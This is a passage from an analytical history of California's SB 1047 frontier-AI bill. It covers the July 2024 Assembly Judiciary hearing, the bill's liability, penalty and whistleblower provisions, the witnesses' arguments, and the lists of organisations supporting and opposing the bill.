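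If the main danger is a malicious user, the law would normally hold that user liable. But a lawsuit against an attacker comes too late to protect the victims and may recover nothing, whereas a developer can take precautions before release. This is a good reason to give developers some duty, but it does not settle how far they should be responsible for what strangers do, which was the opponents' main complaint on 2 July.

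### Ordinary care and reasonable assurance

Section 1714 of California's Civil Code, which state Senate Judiciary Committee staff had listed as existing law in April, already made people responsible for injuries caused by their carelessness. The committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*, an analysis of a later AI bill, describes the rule as covering injuries that result from a person's "want of ordinary care or skill", except so far as the victims brought the injury on themselves. An injured person could therefore sue an AI developer in 2024 without any new law, but would have to show that the developer owed a duty of care, that it did less than a careful developer would have done, and that this caused the injury.

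Under section 1714, a negligence case requires an injury, and the court decides afterward what a careful person would have done. SB 1047 would have set part of that standard in advance by listing precautions that the developer of a covered model had to take. The Attorney General could have sued a company for releasing a covered model without a protocol, even if the model never hurt anyone.

The standard also changed slightly after the hearing. Since June the protocol had needed to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In August Wiener changed this to "reasonable care", which thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, an online commentary on the later version, calls the default standard in common law. A company that ran every test experts recommended but got ambiguous results would have taken reasonable care, but it might not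 have had reasonable assurance, which depends on how confident a developer can be about the result. The difference was small because reasonable assurance did not mean certainty, but it would have mattered most for the first models above the threshold, whose developers had the least experience to go on.

### What the Attorney General could win

Only the Attorney General could bring a civil action for a violation of the developers' safety duties. Injured people kept whatever claims they had under other laws. The table shows what a court could order, using a model that cost $100 million in computing power as an example.

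| Remedy | When a court could grant it | For a $100 million model |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty, first violation | Any violation | Up to $10 million |
| Civil penalty, later violation | Any further violation | Up to $30 million |
| Order to shut down or delete the model | Only after harm, or with an imminent risk to public safety | Loss of the model |
| Damages, including punitive damages | When the violation injured someone | Depends on the injury |

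The amendments kept the penalty caps of 10 and 30 per cent that CalChamber had criticised in April but changed what they were a percentage of. The version before the committee on 2 July used the cost of developing the model, excluding labour. The text printed on 3 July used the cost of the computing power used for training, at average market prices for cloud computing. For a developer that spent $100 million on computing and $20 million on data, the maximum penalties would fall from $12 million and $36 million to $10 million and $30 million.

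The new formula was slightly more lenient and much easier to apply. The Attorney General could estimate the training cost from the number of operations and the price of renting chips, without arguing over a company's accounts. A company that used its own chips could not claim that training had cost it almost nothing.

The penalties were small for companies of this size. Painter had told the Privacy Committee that tests might cost up to several million dollars. A developer that saved $5 million by skipping them and risked a $10 million penalty would lose money on average only if its chance of being fined was above one half. For a later violation, with a $30 million cap, the threshold would be one in six. On 2 July Wiener reassured the committee that the Attorney General lacked the capacity to "run around suing everyone" and would act only in extreme cases. Such rare enforcement answers the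 fear of constant lawsuits, but it also means that the penalty alone might not have deterred much.

The other remedies were more frightening, because a company that lost its model would lose the whole $100 million and the income it expected. Deletion required actual harm or an imminent risk, but the harm did not have to be a critical harm. The final text listed death, bodily injury, harm to property and theft, with no minimum amount. A judge would probably not have ordered a frontier model deleted because it had helped someone steal a laptop, but the wording did not prevent it.

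In July, the bill's penalties did not depend on harm. Wiener gave the correct condition in his opening statement, where he said a developer could be sued only if it had neglected its duties. Later in the hearing he obscured this by telling Patterson that a catastrophic harm must also have followed. In August he amended the bill to limit most civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, which made what he told Patterson roughly true.

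### Affiliated companies

In April Wiener had deleted the provision that made all defendants in a case jointly liable for the penalties. The bill kept a narrower rule for affiliated companies. A court would ignore their legal separation and make each liable for the whole amount if they had purposely and unreasonably structured themselves to limit or avoid liability, and if that structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties or a court order.

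A rich company could train a model through a subsidiary that owned nothing except rented computing time. After a violation, the subsidiary could go bankrupt and leave the state with nothing to collect. Under this rule the Attorney General could have reached the parent, but only after proving that someone had set up the subsidiary for that purpose. The rule would not have applied to an investor that had merely bought shares in the developer. California courts already disregard sham companies in some circumstances, so the rule would mostly have made an existing power explicit, while requiring judges to use it when the rule's two conditions were met.

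The final bill also voided contract terms that passed a developer's liability under the bill to customers in exchange for access to its products. Without this clause, a developer could have required every startup that used its model to pay its penalties. It was probably the most useful clause in the enforcement section for small companies that built on large models, although neither side mentioned it at the hearing.

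### Employees who report a danger

Since its early versions, the bill had protected employees who reported violations to the Attorney General. In June, according to CalMatters, Wiener told the Privacy Committee that he was refining these protections with the Judiciary Committee, and on 2 July he accepted the Judiciary Committee's amendments.

According to BillSponsor's summary, the final version was wider than the March one. Employees could go to the Labor Commissioner as well as the Attorney General. The ban on silencing or punishing them applied to a developer's contractors and subcontractors too. The final version protected employees who had reasonable cause to believe that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as well as those who thought the developer was breaking the rules.

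The last of these was the most important. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law. It might not protect a researcher who discovers that a model gives dangerous help with pathogens even though the employer has followed its protocol. Current and former AI company employees had complained about this gap in the open letter that began the Privacy Committee's analysis, writing that ordinary protections concern illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

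Extending the whistleblower protection to contractors made sense because AI companies often hire outside firms to test their models. A tester at such a firm may see the worst results and be easy to replace. However, the protection covered reports to two state offices but not to journalists. An employee who thought the Attorney General had ignored a warning would have had to rely on other laws.

Whistleblowers would have been important to the rest of the enforcement scheme, since a skipped test leaves little trace outside the company. The penalties' deterrent effect depended on the chance of being caught, and every employee willing to report a skipped test would have raised that chance. No member asked about the whistleblower protections on 2 July, and no witness discussed them.

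The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reports that SB 53, the 2025 law, kept enforcement by the Attorney General but capped civil penalties at $1 million, down from $10 million in an earlier draft, and left contractors out of its whistleblower protection. The enacted text requires large developers to let certain employees report dangers anonymously inside the company, and lets whistleblowers who win in court recover their lawyers' fees.

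### Wiener and his witnesses

Wiener spent much of his opening statement correcting what others had said about the bill. According to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024), he said he welcomed opposition but wanted people to describe the bill accurately. He had circulated a six-page letter answering the critics, which Kalra later praised as thorough.

Wiener mainly disputed the claim that developers would go to prison. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* had argued that developers would have to imagine every possible bad use of their model and could face perjury charges if they failed. Wiener called this a scare tactic. He said the bill's perjury provision was the standard one used for driver's licence applications and tax returns, and that it punished lies, not mistakes.

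He was right about the case that Chamber of Progress described, because failing to foresee how a criminal might use a model is not perjury. But California law treats an unqualified statement that the speaker does not know to be true as if the speaker knew it to be false. An officer who certified compliance without checking could therefore have faced a perjury charge even without meaning to lie. The Privacy Committee's amendments reduced this danger by requiring officers to explain how they had checked. Wiener removed the perjury provision in August anyway.

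His first witness was Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, whose sister organisation was a sponsor of the bill. Hendrycks was the first AI researcher to testify as a main witness for the bill. He had helped invent GELU, a mathematical function used in the neural networks of ChatGPT and other leading models, and had written some of the most widely used tests of what AI models can do. He had also worked with Scale AI to make the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of questions that tests whether a model has knowledge useful for building such weapons. He said that technical research alone was not enough and that the bill would give companies a strong incentive to put safety first.

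The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy helps answer the complaint that tests for these dangers did not exist, but it measures the dangers only indirectly. A model that answers virology questions correctly may still be of little help to someone trying to make a virus, and a developer would need further tests to find out.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, who had testified in the Senate, said that the bill would put into law what almost every major AI company had promised in Seoul, and that it "clarifies and reinforces existing law". He added that people had threatened members of his organisation and tried to undermine its credibility because of its work on the bill. He also said that a decade earlier nobody had thought to ask Facebook whether it had even tried to work out how its algorithms affected society. SB 1047 would have required that kind of question, but only about catastrophes, and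 its definitions would have excluded most of the damage that people attribute to social media.

Painter came again to answer technical questions, but as in the Senate, nobody asked him any.

### The engine and the car

Laura Bennett of CalChamber said the bill went far beyond safeguards because it required certain developers to "guarantee that they can prevent certain harms", with criminal and civil liability if they failed. She was still analysing the committee's amendments on liability but expected CalChamber's objections to remain.

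She compared the bill to a law requiring the designers of engines above a certain horsepower to certify that nobody could use those engines to build an unreasonably dangerous car. The designers would be automatically liable for any harm the car did, even if the engine was not defective and they had played no part in building the car. She said this would overturn traditional product liability law and might stop the most advanced AI development.

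Her description of the bill was wrong in two respects. No version required a guarantee, and liability was not automatic, because the Attorney General would have had to prove that the developer had broken one of the bill's rules. Wiener said so when Kalra let him reply. CalChamber's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework Permits Safe Innovation of AI* (2025) repeated the guarantee claim after the veto.

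Courts in California generally do not hold the maker of a sound component, such as an engine, liable for a defect in someone else's finished product unless the maker took a substantial part in designing that product. A developer whose model another company builds into an app could argue that the same rule protects it. SB 1047 would have ruled out that argument for critical harms, at least in cases brought by the state, because the bill's duties applied to the model regardless of which product used it.

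Wiener accepted the comparison and used it to defend the bill. He said that if he crashed a plane into a building, he would be responsible, but the law also requires the manufacturer to design the engine safely. That requirement is meant to reduce the risk of failure and misuse, not eliminate it. He thought the law should place obligations all along the chain from developers to users, and other bills that year covered the users of AI.

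His reply is a fair defence of regulating developers, but engine makers are mostly held responsible for engine failures. They do not usually have to plan for a buyer who deliberately uses a working engine as a weapon. An AI model is different because the information or code it produces may itself be dangerous. A closer comparison would be a laboratory supplier that sells ordinary chemicals and a few very dangerous ones. Few people would object to requiring the supplier to check who is buying the dangerous ones, though they might object to holding it responsible for every customer's crimes. The bill was closer to requiring such checks, since it required developers to take reasonable safeguards but did not require those safeguards to succeed.

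### Open models and the overseas argument

CalChamber's other main witness was Ion Stoica, who had been a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, since 2000. He led its Sky Computing Lab, whose open-source projects included a popular system for running language models and Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' preferences. He had also co-founded four companies, including the data and AI software company Databricks. Three of the four grew out of open-source work at Berkeley. He was the first academic AI researcher to testify against the bill at any of these hearings.

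Stoica supported "reasonable checks and balances" but said the bill would make the world more dangerous. He predicted that if it passed, everyone would be using open models from overseas within a year, probably from China, because the law would discourage people from building them in California. Three of the six best open models on Chatbot Arena were already Chinese, he said. He also expected researchers to leave, because people in a fast-growing field do not want arbitrary limits on their work. He said Chinese doctoral students would go home, and others would move to Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, where funding was generous.

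His ranking shows that Californians had an alternative if local companies stopped publishing models. But Chinese developers had won half of those places without any Californian law, so the ranking is poor evidence about what the law would add. His reason for expecting researchers to leave is also weak, because the limits he objected to fell on companies that trained models costing more than $100 million, which very few doctoral students do. Academics might have been affected if Meta and others had stopped releasing large open models for them to study.

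Kalra asked Wiener what happened to a developer's liability once a model was open. Wiener answered that someone injured by a misused open model could already sue its developer, but that the developer would contest the case and the law was still developing. He said Meta, which he believed was the largest developer of open models, had publicly promised to do the testing. He also listed the changes he had made for open-source developers, which limited the shutdown duty and made anyone who fine-tuned a model heavily enough responsible for the result.

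Both changes were in the bill, but he didn't mention lighter fine-tuning. In those cases the original developer remained responsible for precautions that Privacy Committee staff had doubted it could take. Kalra did not pursue this question, which was the most serious one about open models.

Speakers mostly discussed startups as part of the same argument. Wiener said false claims had spread fear among them. Bennett said startups would lose the chance to build on the newest models, which is a more careful version of the claim that the bill would regulate them. Bennett's prediction depends on how developers would have reacted to the liability rules, and neither side offered evidence about their reaction.

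### Waiting for better tests

Damon Connolly, a Democrat, asked the opponents whether they worried about relying on voluntary promises when the possible harms were catastrophic. He also asked whether they had signed such promises and, if not, why not.

Stoica answered only the first part. He said the bill regulated hypothetical risks with hypothetical tests. He would instead fund a research institute to study how models work, develop tests and publish them. Once a credible test exists, he said, companies run their models through it because customers, competitors and the public expect to see the results. If companies refuse, third parties can run it. He said the state could require testing later if companies still failed to do it once the risks were understood, and that nobody had regulated cars in 1900.

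This was the most constructive proposal any opponent made at the hearings, and Stoica knew from Chatbot Arena how much companies care about a public ranking. But companies compete on rankings that show how good their products are. They have less reason to publish results from a test of how much a model helps with nerve agents, because a good score attracts few customers and a bad one can cause them problems. Third parties can test a released model, but by then its developer may have published the weights.

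Stoica also said that the bill tried to make models safe by limiting their cost and computing power. He argued that safer cars and planes usually cost more, so developers would have to choose between a capable model and a safer one. The bill set no such limit, and a company could spend as much as it liked if it fulfilled its duties under the bill.

Connolly asked in effect whether the state had to wait for a catastrophe. Wiener said people could argue about whether cars should have been regulated in 1900, 1910 or 1940, but a massive number of people had died by the time they were in the 1960s. Hendrycks said voluntary promises were unreliable because companies had been cutting their safety staff. He mentioned that Meta had disbanded its responsible AI team, Microsoft had done something similar, and safety researchers had been leaving OpenAI.

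His examples are relevant but indirect. A company can dissolve a team and still run its safety tests, and he did not name a company that had broken a testing promise. But the examples do show that managers can reverse a commitment to safety quickly and without asking anyone, which was Connolly's worry.

### Patterson's questions

Patterson, who had questioned Wiener in June, was evidently new to the Judiciary Committee. He joked that he was learning that it got every bill he had already heard. He said people from all over the world had contacted him about SB 1047 since the June vote, by every available medium.

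He thought testing models was a good idea, but the penalties seemed heavy to him for something the state had not yet tried. He worried that they might drive investment away, and he asked whether California could first require tests and reports. The state took a similar approach a year later in SB 53, whose reporting duties carry much smaller penalties.

Wiener repeated that only the Attorney General could sue and would rarely do so. As in June, he said that moving to another state would not help a company avoid the bill if it did business in California, and that he had rejected both licensing and strict liability.

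Patterson then asked why the bill should add anything for the Attorney General if people could already sue over harm done by a model.

Wiener answered that the bill "defines a responsibility" to test. He said he wanted to make sure companies tested their models before something went wrong, to reduce the risk that anyone would ever need existing law. He said he did not mean to replace any of that law.

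Patterson ended by asking whether Newsom would support the bill, given his public statements on AI. Wiener replied that he spoke "for Scott Wiener, not Gavin Newsom". As he understood it, the governor accepted the need for regulation but wanted a balance that did not stifle innovation. He said he would eagerly welcome feedback from the administration. He noted that the Legislature had not overridden a veto in almost half a century, so nothing would become law without the governor's signature.

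### Was the liability new?

Wiener and Bennett disagreed about whether SB 1047 created new liability. Wiener said that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer, and that the liability in the bill was "so profoundly more narrow". Bennett said the bill would overturn product liability law.

The first half of Wiener's claim is true but proves less than he suggested, because being able to file a lawsuit doesn't mean being able to win it. The cases that SB 1047 was written for were among the hardest to win under existing law, because a criminal, rather than the developer, would usually have harmed the victim directly. The developer could argue that it had no duty to protect strangers from a terrorist, or that the terrorist's decision was the real cause of the harm. In 2024 no California court had settled how such arguments apply to an AI model. The bill would have given the developer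 a definite duty, which would have removed much of that uncertainty in cases brought by the state.

His comparison of the two kinds of liability was also misleading. The bill's liability was narrower in that fewer people could sue, and on fewer grounds. But Wiener himself said that the bill would not replace existing law, so a developer would have faced both kinds, and its total exposure could only have grown.

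The bill might have helped private plaintiffs, although it gave them no new right to sue. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that people were careless if they broke a law designed to prevent the kind of injury that resulted. A victim could have cited a developer's violation of SB 1047 in an ordinary negligence case. Early versions of the bill provided for model jury instructions based on developers' safety protocols, so its drafters evidently expected the protocols to matter in private lawsuits. A developer that had followed the rules could also have cited its compliance in its defence.

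Bennett's strongest claims, about the guarantee and automatic liability, were wrong. Her argument about third parties was better, because existing law left it doubtful whether a developer had to plan for crimes by third parties, and SB 1047 would have required it to do so, within reason.

Wiener described the bill most accurately in his answer to Patterson. It created a new public duty to test and take precautions, which the state could enforce before anyone was hurt. It left private liability formally unchanged but probably made it easier to prove. Gandhi was therefore right that the bill reinforced existing law, but a company deciding whether to release a model had reason to count the state's new power to sue as an added legal risk.

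### Nine to one

Kalra seconded the motion to pass the bill and said it struck the appropriate balance. He said that neither he, representing San Jose, nor Wiener, representing San Francisco, wanted to stifle innovation in or between those cities. The secretary called the roll, and Kalra left the vote open for absent members. Bauer-Kahan, whose committee had rewritten the bill, did not speak during the discussion.

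LegiScan records nine ayes, one no and two members absent, without names. Nine of the committee's twelve members were Democrats: Kalra, Bauer-Kahan, Connolly, Isaac Bryan, Matt Haney, Brian Maienschein, Tina McKinnor, Blanca Pacheco and Eloise Gómez Reyes. They were almost certainly the nine ayes. If so, one of the three Republicans (Patterson, Diane Dixon and Kate Sanchez) voted no and the other two were absent.

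None of the three announced or explained a vote during the discussion. Only Patterson spoke, and his doubts about the penalties would have been enough to justify a no. But he and Dixon had both declined to vote in committee in June, and Sanchez, who was not on that committee, had not yet had to take a position.

The bill needed seven ayes, so the single no vote did not affect the result. Few bills fail in this committee. Of the 513 sent to it in 2023 and 2024, only two lost a vote there, and according to the committee's own summary, 8 per cent died without one.

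## Who registered support and opposition, from April to July

At the 2 July hearing, 13 organisations spoke against SB 1047 and seven spoke for it. Two weeks earlier, Assembly staff had printed a list of positions with 39 supporters and 19 opponents. The two counts measure different things, and neither includes any of the companies most likely to train a covered model.

### How a name gets onto a list

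An organisation normally gets listed by writing to the committee before staff finish their analysis. Staff list its name under support or opposition at the end of the analysis, and quote a few of the letters. At another Senate Judiciary hearing, according to CalMatters, Umberg told callers who might not get a turn to speak that they could send a letter instead. A letter can be any length and can reach staff while they are still working on amendments. Me-too testimony comes too late to inform that work, but it shows that an organisation cared enough to send someone to Sacramento.

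The person who registers an organization's position is often a professional lobbyist with several clients. The woman who registered opposition to SB 1047 for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz on 2 July had spoken on a housing bill for the state's home builders earlier that morning.

The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) listed nine opponents in April, although Umberg said at the hearing that the committee had received only two letters against the bill. One letter came from Chamber of Progress and the other from CalChamber and seven more associations, which accounts for all nine. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) quoted a letter of support from "a coalition of labs, startups, and other entities", which probably accounts for many of the smaller supporters.

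The lists also don't show which version of the bill an organisation had read. In June, staff quoted passages from Encode Justice and Chamber of Progress that were almost identical to those Senate staff had quoted in April, although Wiener had amended the bill five times since the Senate analysis. The committee's rewrite came out only the day before the hearing, so almost nobody on the June list could have been taking a position on the version the committee passed.

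### The positions compared

The table groups the organisations by kind. Its last column counts those that spoke on 2 July, so it isn't directly comparable with the printed lists.

| | Staff list, April | Staff list, June | Spoke on 2 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Support** | | | |
| Sponsors | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| AI safety and AI policy groups | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| Startups, investors and other companies | 21 | 20 | 1 |
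| Unions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Civic and consumer groups | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Universities | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Support if amended** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Opposition** | | | |
| Technology trade associations | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| General business groups | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Associations from other industries | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| AI investors and open-source groups | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Oppose unless amended** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The grouping is approximate because staff list names without descriptions. For example, Gladstone AI, an AI security company, could go in either of the two largest rows.

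The AI safety groups included Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, and student groups at Harvard and MIT. The companies included Elicit, which makes an AI tool for searching research papers, and White Space Marketing Group.

Support hardly changed between April and June. Thirty-three organisations, not counting sponsors, were on both the Senate committee's April list of supporters and the Assembly committee's June list, but the committees' staff described the supporters differently. Senate staff wrote that "a host of tech companies and labor organizations" supported the bill, although the only union on their list was a council of iron workers. Assembly staff wrote of "a variety of advocacy groups", although more than half of the non-sponsors on their list were companies.

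Opposition more than doubled over the same period, with ten new opponents joining the nine from April. Most of the newcomers had little to do with frontier AI. They included associations of fuel retailers and land title insurers, as well as the Flasher Barricade Association, whose members supply roadside safety equipment. These groups may have worried about liability rules or about AI products they used, but many of them more likely joined because CalChamber, which wrote to the Assembly on behalf of a coalition, had asked them to. The number of opponents is therefore better evidence of CalChamber's reach than of how many industries the bill would have affected.

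The groups that spoke are a better guide than the lists to who was willing to put effort into the bill. On 18 June, eight of the 19 listed opponents spoke. Of the 36 listed supporters other than the sponsors, only the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) registered a position of its own, although Ari Kagan, who testified for a sponsor, had founded a startup on the list. The supporters' low turnout may simply reflect money, since trade associations keep lobbyists in Sacramento all year and most AI safety groups do not.

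### Names that came and went

The Future of Life Institute, the Foresight Institute, ForHumanity, the iron workers' council and Imbue were on the April list of supporters but not the June one. SEIU's California council, Chapman University and the Latino Community Foundation were new on the June list.

The Future of Life Institute was missing from the list of supporters that Assembly staff published on 17 June, but Landon Klein registered its support the next day, as he had at both Senate policy hearings. The institute had most likely written to the Senate but not to the Assembly committee, which compiled its own list. The omission may have had a small practical effect, since Senate staff had quoted the institute's letter several times, but Assembly staff did not include it among the arguments in support.

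Imbue matters more because, according to Wiener, it was the only organisation on the April list that the bill would certainly regulate. It may have withdrawn its support or just not written again. It did not speak at either Assembly hearing, so the hearings don't show which.

Some organisations that were not on any earlier list also spoke. The Bay Area Council, a regional employers' group, opposed the bill at both Assembly hearings. Consumer Watchdog and TechEquity registered support on 2 July. In April, Senate staff had quoted TechEquity's principles for AI, but the group was not listed as a supporter.

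In his floor speech of 21 May, Wiener named the Los Angeles Chamber of Commerce among the bill's supporters. On 2 July, according to CalMatters, a lobbyist for the Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce registered "respectful opposition". Neither staff list includes that chamber on either side. The chamber may have changed its position after the Senate vote, or Wiener may have named the wrong organisation.

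METR was neutral. Its policy director attended three of the four policy hearings, but METR took no position on legislation. Other organizations missing from the lists of supporters and opponents were not necessarily neutral.

### Who spoke for the largest developers

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft are on neither the support list nor the opposition list. Nobody spoke for any of them at the four hearings where the public could testify. Legislators often discussed these companies, especially their promises at the Seoul summit, but never questioned any of them in public about the bill.

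Trade associations took positions on the bill instead of the companies themselves. Google and Meta belonged to Chamber of Progress and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, which both opposed the bill from April on. Microsoft was a long-standing member of BSA, a software association that opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's memberships that spring are harder to establish because associations usually publish only their current members.

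CalChamber provided a main opposition witness at every policy hearing. On 2 July its witness, Laura Bennett, said "our member companies take the safe and secure innovation of AI seriously" without naming any of them.

Acting through an association suits companies, because the association can attack a bill without any member having to defend its own record. It also makes an individual company's view hard to infer, since the association may adopt the position of its most worried members.

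The arrangement made it harder for legislators to question developers, as became clear on 2 July. Damon Connolly's question about signing the voluntary commitments was well suited to Google or Meta, but he was asking a business lobbyist and a Berkeley professor, neither of whom ran a company that could have signed. No committee made a developer explain why it could promise such tests in Seoul but not accept a law requiring them in California.

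The witness with the closest tie to a frontier developer was Dan Hendrycks, who testified for the bill on 2 July. He was an adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, according to Fortune (2024). He did not mention xAI when he introduced himself to the committee.

Wiener may still have heard from the companies whose names are absent. According to CalMatters, he told the Privacy Committee that he had spent months meeting people with concerns about the bill, including large and small technology companies and venture capital firms. Legislators do much of their work on a bill in such meetings, which no list records.

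The developers sent most of their own letters later. Anthropic wrote to Wiener in late July, and OpenAI did so in August. Meta and Google also objected that summer. LAist's *Why Silicon Valley wants to kill this AI bill* reported their view that the bill fundamentally misunderstood the industry and would hamper the state's AI market. Neither staff analysis includes a letter from any of the five companies in its summary of arguments.

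OpenAI's letter asked for federal regulation and endorsed three federal bills, according to *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong. Around the same time, OpenAI supported AB 3211, a California bill that would have required companies to label AI-generated content. OpenAI therefore objected to a state law about the models themselves, not to state AI laws in general.

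### Support and opposition with conditions

In June, staff listed the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, a local anti-surveillance group, as "support if amended". Staff listed BSA and California Life Sciences as "oppose unless amended".

The exemption that California Life Sciences wanted for its industry was the only one of the four conditions to come out at a hearing. The group said on 18 June that it was discussing the exemption with Wiener's staff, but two weeks later its lobbyist again registered opposition unless the bill was amended, so Wiener had not yet agreed to an exemption that satisfied the group. He had good reason to be careful, because an exemption for any company working on drugs could have covered the developer of the kind of model that might help someone make a pathogen. A narrower exemption, for models used only inside regulated laboratories, might have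 been defensible, but nobody described one in public.

Legislators could see that the other three groups had attached conditions to their positions, but not what those conditions were. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and BSA could state only their positions at the microphone, Oakland Privacy did not speak, and staff did not quote any of the three in their summaries of the arguments. A member had to read the Electronic Frontier Foundation's letter or ask to find out what would win it over, and no member asked at the hearing.

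This was a missed opportunity, because conditional letters are often more useful than the others. To work out what would change its mind, a group usually has to identify a specific provision. Umberg had asked opponents for this kind of help in April, when he told them to send wording.

### The interests behind each side

Critics argued that the bill's support came largely from one network. Fortune reported in July that the Center for AI Safety received funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and many of its members see extinction caused by AI as a leading concern. Garry Tan, chief executive of Y Combinator, mocked the movement on social media in response to a list of affiliated organisations that backed SB 1047, some of them funded by Skype co-founder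 Jaan Tallinn.

The criticism is partly right. Open Philanthropy had also given money to Redwood Research and to ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, a training programme for AI safety researchers, both of which were on the April and June lists. Counting every AI safety group as an independent judgement would therefore overstate how widely the concern was shared. Some supporters also stood to gain work from the bill. ForHumanity, for example, writes criteria for auditing AI systems and trains auditors, so compulsory audits would have created demand for its work, although it had left the list by the time Assembly staff added the audit requirement.

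But the network does not account for the whole coalition. Economic Security California Action, one of the three sponsors, was mainly interested in corporate power. It wrote to the Senate committee that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to both cloud computing and large models, and could give better terms to businesses they owned or favoured. It used this to argue for the bill's pricing rules, an argument that does not depend on models being dangerous. SEIU, Consumer Watchdog and the Latino Community Foundation are not AI safety organisations either.

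On 2 July, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice complained of attacks on the group's credibility. He answered that young people would have to live with the results of AI and that the bill affected only the largest companies, but he did not discuss anyone's funding. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, also backed the bill, partly because it protected whistleblowers, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill in California* (2024).

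Supporters made a similar criticism of their opponents. In April, Wiener challenged Chamber of Progress over its members, and Sneha Revanur later told the Privacy Committee that "Big tech" was fighting the bill with "destructive fearmongering".

CalChamber responded by pointing to its many small members, and the weather forecaster testified alongside it in June. This shows that small firms were worried, but not that the bill would have regulated them. Chamber of Progress replied that it was defending newcomers against the advantage the bill gave to derived models, an advantage the June amendments narrowed. Its page *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* also quoted a letter against the bill from groups outside the industry, including the American Consumer Institute and the International Center for Law & Economics, neither of which was on the April or June list.

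The interests behind each side, such as an association's members or a safety group's foundation funders, did not make its arguments wrong, but they gave legislators a reason to check disputed factual claims. Legislators could have checked some, such as the catch-22, by reading the bill. The claim that open-source developers would stop publishing was much harder to check. Meta, the largest of these developers by Wiener's account, was the obvious company to ask, but it did not testify.
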